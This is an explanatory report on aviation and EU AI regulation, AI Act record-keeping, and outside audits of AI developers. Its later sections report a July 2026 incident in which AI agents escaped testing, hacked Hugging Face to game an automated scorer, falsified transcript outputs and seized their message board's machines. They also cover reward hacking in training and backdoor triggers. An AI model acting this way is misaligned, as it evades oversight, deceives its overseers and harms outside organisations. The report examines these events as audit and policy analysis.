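EASA does not yet have final rules for AI. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness". The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include record-keeping. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Until the rules are final, EASA can handle early applications by writing special conditions for each case.

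In June 2026 EASA also released a draft of its next guidance paper, which extends the earlier guidance to reinforcement learning, to AI based on explicit symbols and logic, and to advanced automation with little or no human intervention.

The industry standard is late. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, has been working on the subject since 2019. SAE calls the draft ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a plan to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft and gives a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

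The first edition will exclude the most dangerous uses. Aviation software gets a level from A to E based on the worst effect its failure could have, with E meaning no effect on safety. The frequencies below are the usual limits for large aeroplanes.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Acceptable frequency per flight hour | Covered by the draft standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | No |
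| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | No |
| C | Major, with a significant increase in the crew's workload | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |

EASA has set the same limit for its first approvals. It also refuses to lower a network's level just because it is a small part of a larger system. Daedalean sought level C for traffic detection, and the Collins altitude function is level D.

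### A good process can still produce a bad model

A developer could follow every step of the W and still end up with a network that makes a dangerous mistake in a combination of circumstances that nobody thought to test. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a related concern, that the draft standard concentrates on the development process and gives too little attention to the deployed model. The FAA wants developers to set requirements for measurable properties of the model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data covers the valid inputs, and then to show that the deployed system meets them.

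This process has a precedent in ordinary aircraft software. No practical amount of testing can show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, so regulators have long relied partly on how carefully people wrote and reviewed it. But reviewers can read ordinary software, and careful data collection only partly makes up for being unable to read a neural network.

Operating limits reduce the problem by keeping the system out of situations where there is no evidence that it works. A landing system tested only in daylight can be barred from use at night, which is easy to enforce. It is harder to tell when runway markings are too faded or haze is too thick for the system.

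Runtime monitoring uses a separate part of the system to detect inputs unlike those in the development data, and then warns the crew or disregards the network's output. Cima and colleagues treat it as essential, because a guarantee about performance on new data holds only if that data resembles what the developer planned for. A monitor can catch an obviously strange image but may well miss one that looks ordinary and still causes the network to make an error. The developer also has to provide evidence that the monitor works.

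Restricting neural networks to levels C and D is the most convincing safeguard, because it limits the damage even if the assurance is wrong. It is also an admission that the evidence is not yet good enough for anything more critical. The restriction also relies heavily on pilots, and EASA expects that they may trust such systems too much or too little. A pilot may look out of the window less often after a traffic detector has worked for months.

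None of these measures is designed to catch a dishonest developer. Learning assurance looks for errors, and the committee has left information security out of the first edition of its standard. Someone who planted a hidden trigger in the training images could produce a network that passed every test, as long as the trigger never appeared in the test set. The audits make this riskier to attempt, because inspectors can ask where the data came from and compare records made at different times, but inspectors still rely largely on records that the developer wrote.

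### Models that keep learning or have no fixed use

The FAA's first approvals will cover only "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and not "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. The draft standard has the same restriction. If a landing system updated its weights after every flight, the bound from the test set would no longer apply to the model in use. Each aircraft might soon have a different version, trained on images that nobody had checked or labelled. The operator could periodically freeze the system and test it again, but each approval would still cover a fixed model.

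Reinforcement learning causes a related difficulty even if the developer freezes the model before use. In the supervised learning that the draft standard covers, people can collect and check the examples before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, often in a simulator, and learns from the results. Its behaviour determines much of the data, so an inspector verifying that data also has to examine the simulator and the reward.

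General-purpose models such as chatbots fit the W-shaped process worst, because its first step is to define the operating conditions and these models have hardly any to define. A developer can list the runways and weather in which a landing system should work, then check whether 10,000 images represent them fairly, but nobody can draw a representative sample of everything people might type into a chatbot. Testers can still measure how a model does on a chosen set of questions, or search it for hidden objectives, but they cannot turn the result into an error rate for all its uses. The statistical bound also assumes that inputs arrive at random, while some users deliberately look for inputs that make the model fail.

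A developer could apply the W to one narrow use of such a model, for example summarising maintenance reports for an engineer who checks every summary. It could define the reports, collect a sample and measure the errors. The steps that cover the original training data would be much harder, because another company may have gathered that data years earlier with no particular use in mind.

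## The EU AI Act: records kept for a regulator who comes later

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both narrow systems with a defined use and general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. It relies mostly on deferred inspection. Developers, whom the Act calls "providers", keep a record of how they built a system so that a regulator can ask for it later, and no inspector has to be present while a model trains.

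The regulator for general-purpose models is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. National authorities supervise most other systems. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

The Act also has rules for "high-risk" systems, which could endanger people or treat them unfairly. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring and software that sorts job applications as examples. An amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 and, for systems built into regulated products, 2 August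 2028.

### Records for high-risk systems

Article 11 requires the developer to write technical documentation before it puts a high-risk system on the market, and to keep that documentation up to date. Annex IV lists the required contents, including the main design choices, the computing resources used in development, the origin of the training data, and how people selected, labelled and cleaned it. The people responsible for the tests must date and sign the test reports. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

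Under Article 18, the developer must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. SpringLex's *Article 18 Documentation keeping* lists the other records to be kept, including quality management documents and any decisions by outside assessors. Each member state must decide how the documents will stay available if the developer goes bankrupt within that period, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX.

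Article 12 also requires automatic logs, which record what the system does in use but not how it was trained. For a system that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, the logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. Article 19 requires the developer to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The organisation using the system has the same duty for the logs it controls.

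Suppose a company starts selling software for sorting job applications in January 2028. The company must keep the software's documentation available until January 2038. If the software ranks an applicant last in March 2028, the log of that decision may be gone by October unless another law requires the company to keep it longer. An inspector who receives a complaint two years later could still read how the developer tested for bias, but might find no record of how the software treated this applicant.

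### Records for general-purpose models

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document its training and testing and to give the documentation to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must state the model's architecture and number of weights, explain the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices, and describe where the data came from and how the developer filtered it. It must report the computing power used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. For the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", the developer must also include its evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

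Developers of openly licensed models may be exempt from some of this, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the extra duties for the most advanced models apply to open ones too.

Article 53 sets no retention period. Article 54 partly fills this gap by requiring developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the documentation. A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will meet their obligations, sets further retention periods. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

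| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Developer | 10 years after release |
| Logs of a high-risk system in use | Developer and user organisation, for the logs each controls | 6 months |
| Annex XI documentation of a general-purpose model | EU representative of a foreign developer | 10 years after release |
| Earlier versions of that documentation | Signatories of the Code | 10 years after release |
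| Descriptions of an advanced model's evaluations and safety measures | Signatories of the Code | 10 years after release |
| Records about serious incidents | Signatories of the Code | 5 years |

Outsiders get much less information, mainly a summary of the training content, which the developer must publish using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. For text and other material from the web, the template calls for large developers to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. An honest summary could therefore omit a photographer's small website. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and may explain gaps where the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover.

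In January 2026, five months after the duty began, the leading companies' disclosures were still vague, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

### What the developer does not have to keep

Annex XI requires the developer to describe the training run, but the Act does not require a full training transcript to be kept. The Commission can ask for more information than Annex XI lists, but it cannot obtain a checkpoint that the developer has already deleted.

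The developer also writes the documentation, which is due at release, possibly months after the decisions it describes. At Rokkasho, inspectors photographed pipes as workers installed them, whereas a regulator under the Act would receive the developer's own account afterwards.

The Act also does not require a developer to publish a commitment to its records. Signatories of the Code promise to protect their documentation from "unintended alterations", which does not cover a developer deliberately rewriting its own files. Keeping earlier versions helps only if nobody has rewritten those too.

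Documents the AI Office already holds are safer from later changes. Developers submit some documents through a secure platform that the European Commission says protects their integrity and authenticity. These include reports of serious incidents and, for the most advanced models, a Model Report on the risks and the measures taken against them. If a developer later gives a different account, the AI Office can compare it with a copy the developer cannot change. The copy may have been wrong from the start, but the developer has to keep to its original account or explain the change.

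### When an assessor may examine the data and the model

For some high-risk systems, an independent assessor called a notified body must approve the system before sale. Under Annex VII, the notified body first examines the technical documentation. If its task requires it, it also gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. It can require further tests, and it runs its own if the developer's are unsatisfactory. If the training data doesn't meet the Act's requirements, the developer must retrain the system before applying again.

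The assessor may examine the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary to judge whether the system complies. It must also have exhausted every other reasonable means of checking, found them insufficient, and made a reasoned request.

This order protects trade secrets and avoids work that may prove unnecessary. It also favours a developer whose paperwork is false but consistent, because an assessor who has found nothing wrong in the documents will struggle to argue that they are insufficient. Access to the data is more useful here, because an assessor who can search the training images for wet runways at dusk can check the claim that there are enough of them. However, the developer still chooses which dataset to present as the one it used.

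Most high-risk systems never go through the Annex VII procedure, which applies mainly to biometric systems whose developers have not followed recognised technical standards in full. For exam scoring, recruitment and most of the other listed uses, the developer checks its own compliance. Products that already need an outside assessor, such as many medical devices, keep their existing procedure, and that assessor gets the same access to the data and the model as under Annex VII.

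National authorities can still investigate after a system is on sale. They get full access to the documentation and datasets, but under Article 74 they may see the source code only if they need it and checks based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

### From dialogue to fines

The AI Office usually begins with what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and the developer discuss how the model meets the rules. If these do not settle the matter, the Commission can send a formal request for information. According to its *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask for the required documentation or anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer must reply, and remains responsible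 for the answer even if its lawyers supply it.

The Commission can conduct its own evaluation of the model if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can appoint outside experts and request access through an API (an interface that gives black-box access) or by other technical means, including access to source code.

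"Other technical means" could cover a great deal. A draft of the procedural rules would have let the Commission inspect source code, weights and the infrastructure on which a model runs, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. Access to the weights would allow much more thorough tests than access through an API. The Commission has also adopted an implementing regulation on evaluations and fines, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

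The Commission can also require the developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk, and can restrict the model or order it off the EU market. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can fine the developer up to €15 million, or up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer that refuses access for an evaluation or gives a misleading answer can face the same maximum fine as one that breaches the underlying duty.

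### The first requests

A few months before these powers took effect, the Commission could examine the newest models only if their developers agreed. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to Mythos, the model that had set off the debate about AI and hacking that spring. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

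In June, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said then that from August developers would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, grant access to models. Anthropic had already offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access.

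Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, quoted in AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). But the first requests went out before then, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had said they had been sent.

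Mondaq's briefing describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the AI Office's informal dialogues. The AI Office required these companies to supply the summaries and explain how they were complying with copyright law. AFP and Borak use the figure of more than 30 for the requests as a whole, so it is not entirely clear how many companies were in each group.

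These missing summaries were an easy place to start because summaries have to be public, so anyone could see that a company had not published one. A dataset left out of a published summary is much harder to notice.

Article 91 requires developers of general-purpose models to reply to the letters, despite their title, "Simple request for information". The title could mislead because, for some AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, a company may decline to reply to a "simple" request, according to the Mondaq briefing.

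### Questions about the summer's incidents

That July, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies told the Commission before the news became public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about such losses of control and how well humans can still monitor advanced models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

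Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the two companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), an article in a Portuguese business newspaper, Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It therefore wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had occurred in Europe. A Commission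 spokesperson said it was also asking how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to a news report summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

The Commission may soon open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to do so that month or in January. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, who also said the Commission had asked about the incidents in October. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

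Any such case will depend partly on whether the Act applies. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

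The exemption also matters for training, which happens before release. Once a developer releases a model, it has to document the run that produced it, so the record covers work done during the exempt period. A developer that trains a model and never releases it may have no such duty, because the definition of a provider quoted on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* page covers those who develop a model and place it on the market. The developer must still notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, but the regulator could have no record of an abandoned experiment below that level.

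### Testing records the developer wrote

A regulator can learn quite a lot by checking whether the figures in Annex XI agree. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. For Meta's Llama 3 model, this gives

6 × 405 billion weights × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

which matches the figure Meta reported. The training time and energy use provide further checks, because a given number of chips can only do so much work in a month.

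Developers have a reason to understate this figure, since the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in the systemic-risk category, which carries extra duties. To claim 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations for the same model, Meta would also have had to cut its reported token count to about 3.7 trillion or understate the number of weights. The Commission could count the weights if it obtained the model, but nobody can tell from a finished model exactly how many tokens it was trained on. The Commission might notice that the model performed suspiciously well for so little data, which would justify more questions but would not prove the claim false.

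If a developer omitted a whole stage of reinforcement learning from its records, along with the data, time and electricity that stage used, the remaining figures would still add up. Invoices from a cloud company or an electricity supplier might expose the gap, but Article 91 provides for requests to the developer, not to its suppliers, so the regulator would have to ask the developer for the invoices.

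An evaluation under Article 92 would also help test a developer's claims about a model. If testers found that the model readily gave dangerous instructions the developer said it refused, they would have direct evidence against that claim. They might also get the model to repeat long passages from a book the developer said it had left out of the training data. If the model does not repeat the book, they have learned very little, since models do not memorise all their training data.

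An omission is probably more likely to come to light through someone who reports it. The AI Office has set up a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with developers, and another for companies that build products on somebody else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Either group might notice that the official description does not match the model they work with. Victims of the summer's incidents could also report what had happened to their systems, but a dataset missing from the documentation has no victim who would notice in the same way, except perhaps a copyright holder who recognised their own work.

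### Do the penalties make up for this?

Defenders of this arrangement can reply that tax authorities also rely on returns taxpayers write themselves, and that the threat of investigation keeps most people reasonably honest. The Commission can ask a precise question, fine the developer for a misleading answer, and evaluate the model if the answer is not good enough.

A precise question makes it harder to hide something by leaving it out. A developer could omit a failed run from a general account of training without saying anything false. If the Commission asks for a list of every run above a certain size, leaving one out makes the answer incomplete, and the developer can be fined for that alone. Many people at a large company would know about a big run, so managers who signed an incomplete list would have to trust all of them to keep quiet.

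But the fine deters only if there is a reasonable chance of being caught. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. If hiding a training stage would save it €60 million, and it cared only about money, a 10% chance of paying the maximum would deter it. If it expected the Commission to impose a third of the maximum, the chance would have to be 30%. Being ordered off the European market could cost far more than either fine, so even a small chance of that might deter it. But the AI Office would first have to find the omission, and in June it had only 40 people working on safety.

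Fines are also little use when the developer does not know the answer. Virkkunen told ECO that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Such a company can answer every question honestly and still give the Commission a wrong account of events. The threat of a fine could push it to keep better logs in future, but cannot recover information that nobody recorded.

Several European organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, pointed out in an open letter to EU leaders (summarised by Uuk) that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Verifying claims about computing power would require evidence the Act does not yet require, such as protected records from the chips or a cryptographic proof of the work done.

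## The July 2026 OpenAI incident: outside auditors reconstruct what happened

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

When the Commission questioned OpenAI about its incidents that autumn, it had to rely on the company's answers. By then, three outside researchers had read the messages and reasoning of the agents (AI systems that can work on a task by themselves for a long time). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings in August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’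 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which also details their methods and what they could not check.

### The terms of the review

On 29 July METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour.

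OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The review also excluded the company's safeguards, its handling of the incident, its plans to prevent another one, and how training had produced the behaviour.

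The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but after they found gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. They could not search the company's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and often got it. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee, but it used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis and values that use at roughly $400,000.

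OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. The first page states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. A statement like this lets an auditor warn readers about a serious cut without revealing what the developer removed.

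OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and METR made corrections and changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. METR depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. It says this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Testing whether the records were complete

The researchers had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, that the agents had improvised inside a shared software service. The other was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

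For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the agent behind only three of them. OpenAI searched harder and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

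So the auditors had been working with less than a third of the evidence. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead them, but anyone who had not run this test would have thought 285 long transcripts full of hacking were enough.

On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the auditors already had. This time it used a simple rule, selecting the transcripts from the test between 7 and 13 July that contained the message board's address. The auditors could tell exactly what this rule would leave out, unlike with the earlier selection. They repeated their own test with the roughly 1,300 transcripts they now had. They traced 93 of the 100 messages to the exact actions that produced them, and another six to the agent probably responsible.

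The spot-check formula needs a small extension to deal with one failure. If a share *f* of all messages came from agents missing from the transcripts, the chance of finding at most one such message in 100 would be

(1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰ + 100*f*(1 − *f*)⁹⁹.

This falls to 5% when *f* is about 4.7%. The researchers could therefore be 95% confident that authors included in their transcripts wrote at least 95% of the messages. Some of the transcripts had gaps or broke off early, so METR estimates it had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

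The test worked because the agents had left traces in two places. However, a sample from the board cannot include messages that agents sent some other way. The researchers found that agents had also exchanged files through outside services. Their searches suggested that these exchanges were a small part of the total, but they had no complete set of them to sample.

### What the auditors concluded

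OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but without some of its usual safeguards during the test.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers without the attack.

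The auditors needed the reasoning records to establish this motive, because an agent searching for answers and one searching for clues about the scorer might download the same files. The records also showed that agents often knew the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried.

### Evidence that the suspects could alter

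The agents were interested in changing their transcripts, again to fool the scorer. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had falsified the recorded output of a command. The examples METR found were all small, obvious experiments, and none involved an agent rewriting an earlier part of its transcript. But METR acknowledges that it might have missed more sophisticated forgeries.

The message board may also be an unreliable record, because agents had gained control of the machines it ran on by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents deleted or edited much, partly because they had little reason to, but could not rule this out.

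There was too much material for anyone to read in six days, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to other AI agents. These agents ran twelve searches of all the transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving humans or tampering with records, and wrote well over a thousand pages. The researchers checked what they could by hand. They caught one agent that had left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another that had invented differences between two datasets. An early search for deception missed all the falsified outputs.

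The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which made bad behaviour sound more reasonable. METR did not catch the model lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Also using another company's model would have provided a partial check. OpenAI would probably not want to send its transcripts to a competitor, but auditors could run an open-weights model on OpenAI's premises.

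### Where OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. METR had not seen it in advance, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope.

The two reports give different motives for the attack. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes METR and Redwood as saying nearly all the agents' effort went into persuading the scorer that their answers were legitimate. METR's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why the agents kept going after they could already produce the answers.

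OpenAI and METR also seem to disagree about tampering. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive, but METR found falsified outputs in transcripts OpenAI supplied. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a separate record. Someone with access could settle this by comparing one of the 96 transcripts with the record the monitors received.

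OpenAI told METR that on 6 July it replaced the software service that hosted agents' messages, and in doing so erased those left before July's main test. But OpenAI's report says that it preserved the old service's storage, and its timeline gives the exact time of a message from May. The new service may have started empty while the old data survived elsewhere. If so, auditors could still examine the earlier messages.

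OpenAI's account covers two important subjects that METR's does not. The first is how the company missed the warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to a test in which agents were using an improvised message board. They advised that nobody needed to stop the test. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The second subject is OpenAI's current monitoring, which the company claims would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR had no mandate to check that claim.

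OpenAI also went back through the reasoning its models had produced in earlier runs and found that cheating had increased over the training that led to the research model. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Deferred inspection worked here because OpenAI had kept the reasoning and could search it for a pattern months later. But OpenAI itself chose the runs, defined cheating and published the resulting graphs.

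OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but OpenAI's report gives outsiders less information than METR's does. Forlini points out that it omits the exact prompt the agents received, and a commentary on the LessWrong forum, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, criticizes it for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning.

### How much assurance an audit gives

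An audit can range from a few tests of a public chatbot to a search of a company's internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

AAL-1 is the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models.

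At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon.

At AAL-3, auditors take fewer of the company's claims for granted than at lower levels. At AAL-4, they can rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their conclusions. Neither level is feasible yet, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and trials to make them feasible.

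A higher level needs wider access, which could include a model's internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff. It also needs continuing work, because companies change their models often and a conclusion may be out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold and to expire when those conditions change. They suggest periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring in between.

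Brundage and colleagues wrote before the incident, so placing METR's review on their scale takes judgement. AAL-1 seems the fairest rating, although parts of the review exceeded it. METR had deep access, with more than a thousand transcripts that included the original reasoning, and the test against the message board reduced the need to trust OpenAI's selection. But OpenAI defined the period, supplied all the data and could edit the result, and the review excluded the safeguards and management decisions that an audit of the whole company would have to cover. METR saw no sign that anyone had redacted the transcripts, but it had to take OpenAI's word that nobody had. AAL-4 requires an audit to be able to rule out determined deception by the company, which this review could not have done.

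Some of the paper's contributors work for METR or other organisations that assess AI systems, which would get more work if the proposal succeeded. That does not make the levels wrong, but people other than auditors should help decide which level a developer needs.

### From one review to permanent access

METR's review was narrower than it had asked for. Before the review began, METR called for independent investigations that would also trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

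Permanent access would make that easier, because an evaluator who already works inside a company does not have to spend the first two days learning which datasets exist. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The pledge covers developers' practices as well as their models, so evaluators could in principle examine the questions about management that METR had to leave out.

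A pledge of this kind leaves the company in control of the terms. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash. The commenter argued that if companies will not offer such access voluntarily, legislators should consider requiring it after sufficiently serious incidents.

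METR was much more positive, calling OpenAI very forthcoming and the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable. OpenAI gave METR far more information than the law required it to publish, and two of the three visits happened because the company agreed to fill gaps the auditors had found. But OpenAI could have declined to invite them back, and the public would then have had a report based on less than a third of the evidence.

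An auditor that the company pays may also go easy on it to keep the contract. METR avoids this motive by refusing fees, but it still needs the company's permission to do the next audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. These measures would help with fees and careers, but auditors would still need to be invited unless they had a legal right of access, like the Commission's right to evaluate a model.

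### The October dismissals

Auditors also depend on employees who will explain the records to them. On 8 October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, published a letter to the company's safety leadership. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, wrote that the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied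 that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it (The Insider, *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*).

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not dismiss anyone for raising safety concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company told the Wall Street Journal that an investigation had confirmed the violations and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI has not published the details. It also says it agrees with the letter's recommendations and remains committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

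Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company may have good reasons not to describe a breach of confidentiality in public, but a company with a weak case would also have reason to stay silent. Thezvi sides with the researchers but allows that the dismissals might turn out to be justified.

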